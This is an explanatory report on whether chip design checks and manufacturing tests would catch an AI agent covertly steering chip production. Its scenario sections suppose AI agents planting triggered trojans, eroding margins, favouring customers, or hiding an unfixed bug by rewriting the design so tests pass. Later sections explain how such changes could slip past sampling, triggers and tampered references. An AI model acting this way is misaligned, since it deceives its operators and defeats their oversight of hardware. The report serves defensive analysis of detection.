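# Would Chip Testing Catch an AI Covertly Steering Chip Production?

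## How a chip is made and checked, and where AI now takes part

Covert steering of chip production means that an AI system uses its role in designing or manufacturing computer chips to change what the factory produces, against its operators' wishes and without their knowledge. This is a practical concern because AI agents now write chip designs, lay them out and test them in simulation, and chip factories use machine learning to tune and monitor their equipment. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a job, run software tools and react to the results. The industry already tests its products heavily, but engineers devised those tests to find accidental problems such as design mistakes, dust, drifting machines and weak transistors. Whether the same tests would expose a deliberate change depends on what each test compares and on who or what prepared the test.

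### From specification to data centre

This section uses Jalapeño, a chip from 2026, as its example. It is an accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, and it is built for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it had designed the chip, that Broadcom had turned the design into silicon, and that Celestica contributes the boards and racks. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), manufactures it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The steps below follow the industry's usual division of labour, but a particular contract may divide the work differently.

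Work starts with a specification of which number formats the chip has to multiply, how much memory it needs, and how much power it may draw. Architects at the design company are responsible for this document. Human reviewers do most of the checking, with help from a software model that estimates how fast the chip would run real workloads.

Engineers then write the design as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between the chip's small storage cells at each tick of the clock and what logic acts on it. RTL looks like a computer program and is stored in a repository like one, alongside blocks that the company licenses from outside suppliers. To check the code, verification engineers run it in a simulator on many test inputs and compare the outputs with a model of correct behaviour. For the most delicate parts, they add formal verification, a mathematical proof that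 a stated property holds for every possible input. They track their progress by coverage, the share of situations in the test plan that the tests have exercised.

Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. An equivalence checker then tests whether the netlist computes the same thing as the RTL. Around this point engineers insert test circuitry, a step called design for test. This circuitry lets a factory machine load values into the chip's storage cells, run the logic briefly and read out the results. Without it the machine could reach little beyond the chip's pins, so whoever adds it decides how much of the circuit the factory can later observe. In a partnership like the one between OpenAI and Broadcom, the design company may hand over its RTL or a netlist, and from then on the partner holds the working files.

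The next step is layout, in which place-and-route software positions every component and draws the wires. The result is a set of geometric shapes on dozens of layers. Timing analysis calculates whether signals arrive before the next clock tick. A design-rule check (DRC) uses the foundry's rules to test whether the shapes can be manufactured. A layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) extracts a circuit from the shapes and tests whether it matches the intended netlist. Once the layout has passed these checks, or managers have accepted the remaining exceptions, somebody gives the final approval (sign-off) and the file goes to the factory (tape-out).

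After tape-out, the design company no longer controls the data that governs production. The foundry or a specialist mask shop computes the masks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern. Printing blurs shapes at this scale, so mask-synthesis software deliberately distorts the pattern to make it print correctly, a step called optical proximity correction. The mask therefore differs from the layout even when nothing is wrong. To check the corrected data, the foundry simulates what the data would print and compares the result with the layout. It then inspects the physical mask against the data. Customers do not usually see the corrections, because these reveal a lot about the foundry's process.

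A wafer then spends months in the factory, or fab, where machines deposit, pattern, etch and polish material in many hundreds of steps. The foundry holds the recipes, meaning the machine settings for each step. Its engineers check the dimensions of sample features against limits, scan wafers for defects, and take electrical readings from small test structures that sit between the chips. Those readings show whether the process is working properly, but not whether the circuit is the one the customer wanted.

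The first finished chips go back to the designers for silicon debug, also called post-silicon validation. Engineers run and diagnose the chips to find design errors that simulation missed. Jalapeño had reached the laboratory by June 2026, when OpenAI reported that engineering samples were running AI workloads at the target frequency and power.

In volume production, a tester checks every chip while it is still on the wafer. The machine touches the chip with probes, applies test patterns through wiring that the designers inserted, and compares the responses with those predicted by simulation. An assembly company then packages the good chips, for accelerators usually beside stacks of memory, and a final test checks the packaged part the same way. Burn-in runs chips hot and at raised voltage so that weak ones fail before delivery. The foundry or a contract test house typically operates the machines,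 while the chip company owns the test program. Separately, a maker or customer tests samples to decide whether to accept a chip design and its manufacturing process for use, a step called qualification. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) lists production qualification as still in progress in late August.

The chips are then mounted on boards, assembled into racks and installed in a data centre. The operator runs acceptance tests on the delivered machines and afterwards monitors fleet telemetry, which is error, temperature, performance and workload data from chips in service. Specialists can also open a finished chip in a laboratory and image its layers, but the normal process does not require this for a chip that works.

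### AI in the design tools

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate electronic design automation (EDA), the software that takes a chip from specification to a manufacturable layout. All three released AI agents or large extensions to them in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) compares what they offer.

These tools used machine learning before agents were added. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in 2020 to search by trial and error for layouts with better power, speed and area. It has been used in more than 100 production tape-outs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, so AI has already shaped commercial chips. DSO.ai searches within options that engineers define, while the newer agents choose their next action themselves. A language model reads the results so far and proposes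 an edit or another run, a conventional program (a simulator, a router or a rule checker) works out the consequences, and the loop repeats until the results meet the target. How much these conventional programs constrain the agent depends on what they compare.

The agents have progressed furthest with RTL, because RTL and its tests are code and a simulator returns a clear pass or fail. Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent writes, verifies and debugs RTL, and its early users include Altera, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Synopsys sells agents under the name AgentEngineer, including one that responds to a failed test by reading the logs, proposing a cause, inspecting the signals and rewriting the RTL locally to confirm that the fix works. Layout is harder for agents. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that a single tool call there can take hours to days, and a trade-off between power, speed and area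 has no clear pass or fail.

Cadence and Synopsys both grade their agents on scales that run up to Level 5, but each defines the levels differently. On the Synopsys scale, which I-Connect007 reprinted from a company release, Level 2 means single agents performing single steps, Level 3 means several agents performing complex actions, Level 4 means a flow that adapts and learns, and Level 5 means autonomous decision making. Synopsys claimed Level 4 in March 2026 and now claims Level 5. Cadence (2026) claimed Level 5 in June for what it billed as the first fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design. When Tom's Hardware asked Knoth, he made the more modest claim of "bounded Level 5 in one domain", with most of the technology at an advanced Level 4. Siemens doesn't give its agents a level. The scales follow no common standard, and Tom's Hardware calls them "a form of marketing scaffolding".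 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said earlier in 2026 that AI had moved a library of standard circuit cells to a new process in a single night, a job that used to take eight engineers ten months. He also said that Nvidia was still "a long way" from having AI design a new GPU end to end.

For covert steering, what an agent can change matters more than its grade. According to Tom's Hardware, Synopsys's implementation agent covers placement, routing, timing, design-rule closure and design for test, through to sign-off, and its manufacturing agent covers mask synthesis and mask data preparation. Synopsys's *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* confirms the mask work but does not list test insertion, so that item rests on Tom's Hardware. Siemens (2026) claims much the same reach for its Fuse EDA AI Agent. Its March launch announcement says the agent analyses and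 resolves design-rule violations, supports test insertion through the Tessent software, and connects to the Calibre tools for optical proximity correction. One vendor's agents can therefore influence a circuit, the wiring through which the factory will test it, and the mask that prints it, which bears on whether several checks could fail together.

Much of this is not yet generally available. Synopsys reports more than 50 customer engagements and plans general availability by the end of 2026. Cadence expected to give early customers its Level 5 functions in the second half of the year. In July, Siemens (2026) announced "self-verifying" agents for forthcoming releases. There are signs of production use, though. Siemens says Nvidia uses the Fuse software in its chip development, but doesn't specify for which tasks.

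Jalapeño is a more telling case, because general-purpose models took part in the design of a chip that will run their successors. OpenAI says AI explored implementations, shortened the design and verification loops, and helped to optimise the arithmetic circuits and bring up the first chips. It says initial design to tape-out took nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, put it at about 16 months, counting instead from the first hiring. Neither figure shows how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI claims only that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process".

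In late September OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to turn such experience into a product. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* describes a model that will operate Synopsys's tools directly, interpret their output and make changes until the work is ready for an engineer to review. The model has no release date. Cadence responded within a month with Maestro, a family of models that it trains by reinforcement learning, using its own deterministic solvers to grade the outputs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, selected customers will get the first access in the last quarter of 2026.

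The available performance figures come from the vendors or their customers. Synopsys (2026) gave the largest in July, when it announced work with Nvidia. It had given a smaller one in March (Synopsys, 2026), when it also promised agent workflows for the entire path from design to manufacturing.

| Company | Claimed gain | What it compares | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster; five weeks to under a day | One loop of RTL validation, in an Nvidia deployment | Not stated |
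| Altera | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort | Altera, in Cadence's release |
| Synopsys, March | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified RTL, against a team effort of four to six months | Synopsys |
| Synopsys, July | Up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage | Time to validated RTL, against its own workflow without agents | Synopsys |
| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% | Productivity in generating RTL | Fujitsu, in Synopsys's release |
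| Siemens | More than 10 times faster | Characterising libraries of standard circuit parts | Siemens |

No independent party has confirmed these figures, and they measure different things against different baselines. AMD, the only evaluator Synopsys named in July, has offered an endorsement but no analysis. Cadence's release says only that Nvidia engineers "will use" the agents. The figures still matter because, if a five-week loop does shrink to a day, the engineers who used to read intermediate results during those weeks will read far fewer of them.

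People keep formal control. Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that humans will define the guardrails and that "the crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven". Siemens builds in access controls, audit trails and human checkpoints. Cadence says engineers supervise outcomes and can inspect the agent's work as needed. But Synopsys also tells customers that they can intervene less as their confidence grows, and no vendor has yet described when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer. Whoever approves a tape-out also cannot read billions of shapes and has to rely on reports from the tools, so the approval is only about as reliable as those reports.

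### AI in the factory

TSMC's use of AI predates the agents. In its 2022 annual report, TSMC said it used machine learning in its fabs for tasks including dispatching, equipment tuning, process control, equipment diagnosis and maintenance, and quality inspection. In its 2024 report, it described systems for fault detection and for "intelligent" control of equipment and process, which keep matched machines behaving alike. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, called the company "a direct user of AI in our fab and research and development operations" (Taipei Times, 2025). Companies write annual reports partly to please investors, but these statements are first-hand and describe production rather than a trial.

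Of the uses TSMC lists, process control deserves the most attention because it changes how wafers are processed. The controller takes measurements from one batch and adjusts machine settings for the next, within limits that engineers set. Inspection software has less scope because it could steer production only by passing bad wafers or rejecting good ones. Micron, the memory maker, uses machine learning for inspection, to find known and new defect patterns on wafers. In Business Standard's *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (2026), a Micron director described the system as live across the company's sites.

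Agents built on language models have only begun to reach the fab. Intel has used several cooperating agents for eight months to manage key equipment in its fabs, according to 이 (2026), *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*, in the Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times. The agents work on live equipment but mostly monitor it. They reportedly found anomalies 30% faster and saved about 7.5 million dollars a year in a single case, though these figures come from industry sources and deserve some caution. Samsung has finished a platform for sharing process data with its suppliers, and hopes to build on it a factory that AI operates without people on the floor, according to a Taiwanese report, TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). Samsung also aims to make all its manufacturing sites "AI Driven Factories" by 2030, according to Law (2026), *Samsung To Shift Manufacturing Operations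 Into “AI Driven Factories” By 2030*.

The AI systems with the longest record in fabs are mostly narrow statistical models, used for tasks such as classifying defect images or slightly adjusting etching times. These models don't make plans, so they have none to conceal. The systems that can plan are recent and work mainly on design files, so for now an AI that covertly steered chip production would most plausibly do it before tape-out.

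### The scenario and what depends on it

Covert steering could take several forms. An agent that edits RTL might leave in hidden logic that does nothing until a particular condition arises, then alters a result or disables a safeguard. Security researchers call this a hardware trojan: a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit or manufacture that serves whoever made the change. Its trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what it then does. An AI system might also shave a safety margin in the design or in a process setting, so that chips pass every test on delivery but wear out years early. A system that sets process parameters or sorts finished chips might, without adding any suspicious circuit, favour some customers' output, for example by giving one company's wafers better conditions than another's.

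The examples also differ in how many chips they affect. Hidden logic in the RTL is a common change, which is present in every chip of the design. Favouring a customer is a selective change, which is present only in some units, wafers or shipments. A change that shortens a chip's life could be common or selective.

An honest mistake by an AI agent does not count as covert steering, and neither does sabotage by a person using an AI tool, though all of these may look identical on a tester. The definition also covers conduct less dramatic than inserting a trojan. For example, an agent assigned to close a verification loop might fail to fix a bug and instead rewrite the design so that the failing test no longer reaches the bug. If the agent conceals this, the factory will produce a chip that the operators did not want and do not know about. This requires no long-range scheme, and current agents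 already edit RTL and judge the results in the same loop.

Covert steering matters because AI models run on chips. The people who decide how many accelerators exist, who receives them and when to switch them off have a form of control over AI that does not depend on its cooperation. If ordinary testing would expose covert steering, that control survives the use of AI in chip design, and companies can use AI to work faster without much worry. If it would not, people could lose that control without noticing, because chips with a property nobody had asked for would still pass their tests and run their workloads. OpenAI and its partners plan to deploy Jalapeño by the gigawatt, and that scale adds to the concern. The second generation is already deep in development, and OpenAI says the models it serves to users help improve the hardware for future models.

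A sceptic could reasonably reply that a chip passes through several companies, each with its own engineers, tools and commercial reasons to find faults, and that a covert change would have to get past all of them.

The launch announcements from Cadence, Siemens and OpenAI describe no case of an AI system covertly steering chip production. This is weak evidence that none exists, since companies are unlikely to report one when launching a product. Even a thorough search of public incidents might not settle the question, because if the industry's tests miss covert steering, the record would look the same whether or not it had happened.

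## How to judge whether a check would catch a change

A test can miss a covert change for several unrelated reasons. The altered chips may never reach the tester, the altered circuit may stay inactive during the test, or the list of expected answers may contain the same alteration as the chip. More testing of the same kind might fix only one of these problems, so it helps to examine each one separately before trusting a check.

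### Five conditions

A check catches a change only if five conditions are met. The check must examine at least one affected unit. The change must be active during the examination. The instrument must be able to detect the change's effect. There must be a sound reference, meaning a trusted design, model or chip to compare with the thing under test. Finally, somebody must act on the difference instead of explaining it away.

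Each condition matters only once the earlier ones hold, so the chance of a catch is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catch) = P(examined) × P(active | examined) × P(visible | active) × P(sound reference | visible) × P(action | sound reference)

The vertical bar means "given", and each factor is also conditional on everything to its left. For example, P(visible | active) is the chance that the instrument registers the effect when someone examines a unit while the change is active.

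Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspection has a 90% chance of including an affected chip and a 10% chance that the change is active at the time. The instrument registers an active change half the time, the reference has a 90% chance of being sound, and engineers follow up 80% of the differences they find. The chance of catching the change is then about 3%. Perfecting every factor except activation would raise it only to 10%, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. Nobody knows most of these figures for a real check, but the formula is still useful because a single factor near zero is enough to show that the check would probably miss the change.

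Software testers have long reasoned in a similar way. Course notes from George Mason University list four conditions for observing a software failure: the test must reach the faulty code, the fault must put the program into an incorrect state, that state must propagate to the output, and the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. These conditions don't cover which copy of the program to test, because all copies are identical. Chips are separate physical objects, so it matters a great deal which ones the tester examines.

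Some checks meet a condition automatically. A test that runs on every chip is certain to examine the affected ones. A microscope image shows an added transistor whether or not it is active, so the activity factor for an image is effectively one.

### Sorting the changes

Researchers often sort hardware trojans by the harm they do. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on finding trojans in RTL code, uses four types: trojans that change what the circuit does, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. These types help in estimating damage but are a poor guide to detection, since a test may easily catch one leak and miss another. The *Trojan Taxonomy* on Trust-Hub, a site that collects sample trojans for researchers, also classifies trojans by when they entered the chip and whether they are always on or triggered. The three distinctions that matter most for judging a check are whether the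 change is common or selective, whether it is always active or triggered, and whether the altered chips stay within their specification.

How many chips a change affects depends largely on where it entered. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), a survey of trojan defences, notes that the earlier a trojan enters the design, the broader its reach. To change only some chips, a person or system must treat those units differently during manufacture. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, give the example of a foundry that makes smart cards for bank logins and uses a separate set of masks to alter a few of them. *TPAD* (2015), a proposal for chips that check themselves, describes how a maker of design software with close ties to a foundry could get a limited number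 of altered chips made alongside the clean ones.

Opening one chip and imaging its layers can expose a change common to every chip, because any chip will serve as the specimen. It may well miss a selective change, because the opened chip is probably clean, and as Ashok and colleagues note, a few clean specimens do not show that the whole batch is clean. Comparing many chips with each other can expose a selective change, because the altered chips differ from the clean ones, but it can't expose a change that every chip shares, because there are no clean chips to compare against.

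An always-active change affects the chip from the moment it powers up, so any test that could detect the effect has a fair chance of catching it. A chip with a triggered change may work correctly until the trigger fires.

A chip that returns wrong results is outside its specification, but a chip whose designer or design agent has used up the safety margin may be slightly slower or hotter than it could have been and still be within the specified limits. Tests that compare chips with those limits will correctly pass the second chip.

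Covert steering could also leave every chip within specification and change only how many there are or who gets them. Favouring one customer's wafers, for example, might affect only the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, in *Hardware Security*, list a related threat separately from trojans: overbuilding, in which a factory makes more chips than the customer ordered. Testing the chips can't reveal altered volumes, yields or allocation, because every chip that arrives is good. Any evidence would be in wafer counts, yield records and shipping documents. The five conditions still apply to an audit of those records, with a production lot or an order as the unit. But the reference is then a forecast of the yield, and yields vary for many innocent reasons.

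### How many chips to examine

For a selective change, P(examined) depends on sampling. If a fraction f of units is affected, one unit drawn at random is unaffected with probability 1−f, so a random sample of n units from a large population includes no affected units with probability (1−f)^n.

One sample size that chip makers use in reliability qualification is n = 231. If 1% of the chips are affected, a sample of that size has about a 10% chance of missing all of them, which is tolerable for many purposes. If 0.1% are affected, or a thousand chips in a production run of a million, the chance of missing them all is 79%. Reducing that chance to 10% would take a sample of about 2,300.

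Sampling is least likely to catch a change when the examination is most expensive, because fewer chips can be examined. A laboratory that can afford to open only five chips will miss a change in 1% of all chips 95% of the time, and a change in 10% of them 59% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the sample is random, but laboratories often receive whichever chips are convenient to send. If all the altered units are in one customer's shipment and the sample comes from another's, the check will miss them, whatever n is. The same is true if whoever picks the sample knows which units to avoid. An AI system that schedules wafers or sorts finished chips might be able to influence the choice, so a careful buyer would take a random sample from delivered stock.

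### Waiting for a trigger

A similar calculation gives a first estimate of P(active | examined) for a triggered change. Suppose the trigger fires when k particular bits inside the chip all have particular values. One uniformly random input pattern satisfies this condition with probability 1/2^k. The probability that N independent patterns all fail to satisfy it is (1−1/2^k)^N, which is very close to exp(−N/2^k), so at least one pattern activates the change with probability of about 1−exp(−N/2^k). This probability is 63% when N = 2^k and 95% when N = 3 × 2^k.

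The table shows how long 2^k patterns take at a billion patterns a second per chip.

| Bits in the condition | One chip | A million chips | A million chips, of which 0.1% carry the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 seconds | 4 microseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 64 | 585 years | 5 hours | 7 months |
| 128 | 10^22 years | 10^16 years | 10^19 years |

Even a short random test would very likely find a 32-bit condition. Random tests on a single chip would not find a 64-bit condition, but a large data centre could, provided that the change is common and the chips all receive different patterns. If only one chip in a thousand carries the change, the search takes a thousand times as long, because testing the other 999 can't reveal it. Random testing would not find a 128-bit condition, however many chips are tested.

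This formula doesn't apply to timers. The survey of information-flow tracking illustrates a "time bomb", a trojan that fires when an internal counter reaches a preset value. Each chip runs its own counter, so testing more chips does not shorten the wait. A timer set to a month of operation would not go off during a week of testing, even on a million chips.

The larger weakness of the calculation is that it assumes uniformly random inputs. Real programs reuse the same memory addresses, handle small numbers more often than large ones, and produce values that resemble those of a moment before. *Analytical Estimation and Localization of Hardware Trojan Vulnerability in RTL Designs* (2020) criticises earlier test-generation methods for using random inputs and ignoring these correlations. The correlations can cause a condition to be met much sooner or much later than calculated. A 64-bit condition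 that matches a common value, such as all zeros, would fire within moments of the chip starting work. Another condition of the same length may require a state that no ordinary program ever produces, so ordinary use would never set it off.

Someone who knows the design can tell these two apart. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, ranks designers above manufacturers as a source of trojans because designers know which internal conditions are rare. An AI agent that writes RTL and reads the simulation results knows much the same things. A foundry that runs the production tests has a different advantage. According to *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Jain, Zhou and Guin, 2021), it can see the test patterns in advance, and once it has seen them, their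 randomness is no longer useful.

Testers can deliberately target rare conditions. Early attempts did badly on large circuits. MERO, which tries to bring each rarely active signal to its rare value many times, activated only 0.2% of the sample triggers in a MIPS processor, according to *DETERRENT* (2022), though its successor TARMAC did 71 times better on average across the circuits tested.

Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, give a more recent measure for processors bought without access to the design. They ran standard benchmark programs on an open-source processor in simulation and noted which internal signals spent at most 5% of the time in their less common state, or changed that rarely. A language model then wrote short programs to provoke these rare events. The team ran the programs on two other processors, which stood in for the bought chips. On one, the programs provoked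 about 79% of the rare events in the units that fetch instructions and access memory, and all of those in the instruction decoder. On the other, they provoked 85% overall. For triggers that need a combination of events, coverage fell to about 60% in the instruction-fetch unit.

These are good results for a tester who cannot see the design, but they slightly overstate how well the method works. The team dropped from its original list any signal that never changed during the benchmark runs, and such signals are natural candidates for a trigger. The 5% threshold for rarity is also far higher than one chance in 2^64.

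Hasan and colleagues also give the formula for combining tests. If test i sets off a trigger with probability p_i, at least one of the tests sets it off with probability 1−∏(1−p_i), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the tests. Ten tests with a 20% chance each would together have an 89% chance. This holds only if the tests are independent. Ten tests with the same blind spot are little more likely to set off the trigger than one, and the same problem arises when one chip passes through many different checks.

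### Seeing the effect

A test may set off a trigger without changing anything the tester records. *AdaTest* (2022) therefore reports both trigger coverage, which measures how many triggers the tests set off, and trojan coverage, which measures how many trojans they detected. Readers should check which figure a paper is quoting. Hasan and colleagues, for instance, report only activation percentages. They could confirm each activation because a simulator shows every internal signal, unlike a finished chip.

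A test of a chip's logic checks only its outputs. Jain and colleagues describe the requirement for detection as a mismatch at an observable output, but a trojan can leak information while every output stays correct. The test can also miss a wrong output. Many chips test themselves and compress thousands of responses into one short number, called a signature, and different responses occasionally produce the same signature. This is rare enough to ignore with accidental faults, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) warns that an attacker could choose a change that produces the same signature as a correct chip.

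The alternative is to measure the chip's physical side effects, such as power consumption, heat, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Extra circuitry may draw a little current even before it is triggered, so these side-channel measurements can sometimes find a dormant change, but they can miss small ones. According to the same 2015 paper, the smallest trojans that side-channel analysis typically detects are three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the original design. Ashok and colleagues imaged the magnetic fields above a chip with a diamond sensor and could detect triggers down to 0.5% of the total logic. They used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, rather than a custom chip. On a processor with 100 billion transistors, 0.5% would be 500 million transistors, and four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole chip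 would still be 10 million. A comparator that monitors 64 bits needs a few hundred. These ratios may not carry over exactly to large chips, and a probe aimed at the right small region would do better, but a few hundred transistors is far below both limits.

### Finding a reference to trust

Every check compares the chip with a reference, and the comparison proves little if whoever altered the chip could also have altered the reference. Most research on hardware trojans assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. The original layout is then a good reference, because it was finished before the factory could change anything. A known-good chip, or "golden chip", would also work, but Ashok and colleagues point out that there may not be one, because the suspected factory made every chip. Hasan and colleagues note that buyers of off-the-shelf processors have neither the design nor a golden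 chip.

Covert steering by a design agent also undermines the layout as a reference. The netlist, the layout, the masks and often the expected test responses are all derived from the RTL, so if an agent alters the RTL, a later check may find that the finished chip matches the altered design perfectly. Only something with a separate origin could reveal the change, such as the specification, an older version of the RTL, or a model that other people wrote without the agent. Specifications are an incomplete defence because they seldom list everything a chip must not do. The value of any proposed reference depends on who produced it and whether the suspected system could have edited it or anything it was built from.

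One remedy is to create a separate origin for the check. *TPAD* does this for engineers who distrust their own software tools. The engineers put the original design and the circuitry that will check it through the tools in two separate runs, so that no tool has access to both. A script then merges the two layouts. A tool that tampers with one half lacks the information it would need to make the other half agree. The engineers still have to trust the script, which is short enough for a person to read, and the RTL they started from, which is too large to read. So the method protects against a compromised layout tool better than against an agent that wrote the RTL.

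Another remedy is to look for oddities in the chips themselves, without an outside reference. Ashok and colleagues compare chips with one another, using software that groups their magnetic images by similarity without labels showing which chips are clean. This suits selective changes. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, compare a single chip's behaviour at different moments. They ran an encryption circuit on an FPGA, recorded its electromagnetic emissions for a thousand inputs, and tested whether the recordings formed one group or two. A second group would suggest that something had switched on. The method flagged all four trojans they had planted and did not flag the clean circuit.

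Because the chip is its own reference, this approach also works on a common change and needs no design files. But the trojans have to fire often. The second group contained between 21% and 50% of the recordings. The decision rule treats any group smaller than 2% to 5% as noise, and it clears a chip if less than about 20% of the recordings look abnormal. One of the four trojans exceeded that 20% threshold by about a percentage point. Tahghigh and Salmani expect that real triggers may appear in only 2% to 5% of recordings, and their rule would clear such a chip. The approach would also miss a change that is always active, because all the recordings would look alike.

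### Acting on the difference

Thresholds like these are strict because false alarms wear out the people who handle them. If 0.1% of a million chips are altered, a test that flags every altered chip and 1% of the clean ones will flag about 11,000 chips, of which only 1,000 are altered. Engineers who investigate a handful will probably find nothing wrong and loosen the test.

Factories also routinely reject faulty chips, and usually have no reason to ask whether a fault was deliberate. If an altered chip fails and is scrapped along with chips that have ordinary defects, the test has kept it from a customer, but nobody has learned of the change. Rekhi and colleagues class testing as a security-critical stage because a compromised test stage lets unsound chips reach the market. The same concern applies to whoever interprets the results. If an agent that diagnoses failed tests, like the one from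 Synopsys, had made the change itself, engineers would hear its explanation first and would have to reject it to find the real cause.

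## Checking the design files before manufacture

The first checks take place while the chip is still a set of files. A whole production run comes from one set of files, and a tool can read all of it, so there is no need to sample. Some of the checks can also detect an unwanted addition before anything triggers it. Each check compares a file with a reference, which is either another file or a list of rules. The reference is usually the weak point, because an unwanted addition will pass if both files contain it or if the rules don't cover it.

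### What each check compares

In simulation, a program called a testbench supplies the inputs and checks the outputs against a reference model, which ideally a separate team has built from the same specification. Simulation reveals a difference between the design and the reference model only if the chosen inputs trigger it. Engineers track coverage by counting the situations in the test plan that have occurred, the lines of code that have run, and the signals that have switched.

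Coverage measures how much of a design's expected behaviour the tests exercised. Even a high figure can't show that the design has no extra functions, because a test plan has no entry for a function that nobody expected. High coverage can also leave most inputs untested. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Feeding it all zeros, then all ones, then all zeros again switches every input bit on and off, which is enough for 100% coverage of the inputs if the measure is whether each bit has switched. Coverage can still help if an extra function is written as separate lines of code, since the report will list those lines as never run and an engineer may ask why they are there. But large projects end with many such gaps, and engineers waive the ones they believe no test can reach.

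For formal property checking, engineers write an assertion, such as "no user program can read memory outside its own area", and the tool searches the states that the design can reach for a violation. It returns a proof, a counterexample or a bounded result, meaning that it found no violation within a certain number of clock cycles. A bounded result is much weaker than a full proof, since 100 cycles of a chip running at one gigahertz last only 100 nanoseconds. Some assertions compare two runs of the same design. To show that a secret s can't reach a debugging port, for example, the tool tries to prove that

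port(x, s₁) = port(x, s₂)

for every sequence of other inputs x and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂. Either way, the proof covers only the assertions on the list.

A logical equivalence checker starts by pairing up the storage cells in two versions of the design, usually the RTL and the netlist. This divides each version into blocks of logic between one set of cells and the next. For each pair of blocks, with functions f and g, it asks whether any input x exists for which

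f(x) ⊕ g(x) = 1,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ. A solver answers by reasoning about the logic instead of trying inputs one at a time. If it proves that no such x exists, the blocks are equivalent, and if it finds one, the engineers get it as an example. Rarity is therefore a poor disguise here. Even with a 128-bit condition, a solver can often work backwards from the altered output and derive the condition from the circuit.

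Equivalence checking has limits too. Engineers exclude some blocks, such as memories, and check them by other means. Where the RTL leaves an output unspecified, the checker accepts any behavior in the netlist. The netlist also contains factory-test circuitry that the original RTL lacks, so engineers usually set the checker to treat that circuitry as switched off, and a clean result then covers only normal operation. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becomes Much Bigger Issue For AI/ML Chips, Tools*, Synopsys scientist Mike Borza pointed out that inserting test circuitry resembles inserting a trojan, since neither is part of the chip's functional specification. The checker also compares only logical values, so an addition that leaked data through the chip's power consumption without changing any output could pass, although the checker would normally list any extra storage cells as unmatched.

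Layout-versus-schematic (LVS) checking starts by extracting a circuit from the drawn shapes. The software identifies a transistor wherever a gate shape crosses an active region of silicon, and it follows touching shapes from layer to layer to find what each wire connects. LVS then checks whether the resulting graph of components and connections matches the graph of the intended netlist one to one. An extra transistor or a missing wire appears as a mismatch whether or not any trigger has fired.

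During layout, software adds amplifying cells along long wires, builds the network that distributes the clock and resizes many cells. It then exports an updated netlist, and LVS normally compares the shapes with that netlist rather than the one from synthesis. To connect the layout to the RTL, the team therefore has to run another equivalence check, between the synthesised netlist and the exported one.

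Design-rule checking (DRC) checks the layout only against the foundry's rule file, which sets limits such as the minimum wire width and the minimum gap between shapes. It doesn't use the netlist, so a trojan passes if its layout follows those rules. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes, in discussing agents that repair design-rule violations, that a clean result shows that the layout follows the rules but not that the circuit does what its designers intended.

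### Following one addition through the files

Suppose the unwanted addition is a small circuit in an accelerator. When a rare condition occurs, it switches off the protection that keeps one customer's program out of another's memory. The table shows how the checks should respond, depending on where the addition enters, assuming the tools work properly and nobody has tampered with their settings.

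| Where the addition enters | Simulation and property checking | Equivalence checking | LVS | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| RTL | May flag it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Netlist after synthesis | Unlikely to flag it | Flags it | Pass | Pass |
| Layout, through the layout tool | Unlikely to flag it | Flags it | Pass | Pass |
| Layout, drawn directly as shapes | Not run on shapes | Not run on shapes | Flags it | Pass, if drawn to the rules |
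| After sign-off | Already finished | Already finished | Already finished | Already finished |

The checks work best against the additions in the middle of the table. If the addition is made in the netlist, the RTL is still clean and can serve as the reference. The protection now gives a different answer from the RTL for some input, and the solver should find that input however rare it is. An addition made through the layout tool also appears in the exported netlist, so LVS finds that the shapes match the netlist, and only the second equivalence check reveals the change. If somebody draws the transistors directly into the layout, the exported netlist doesn't contain them and LVS reports extra components.

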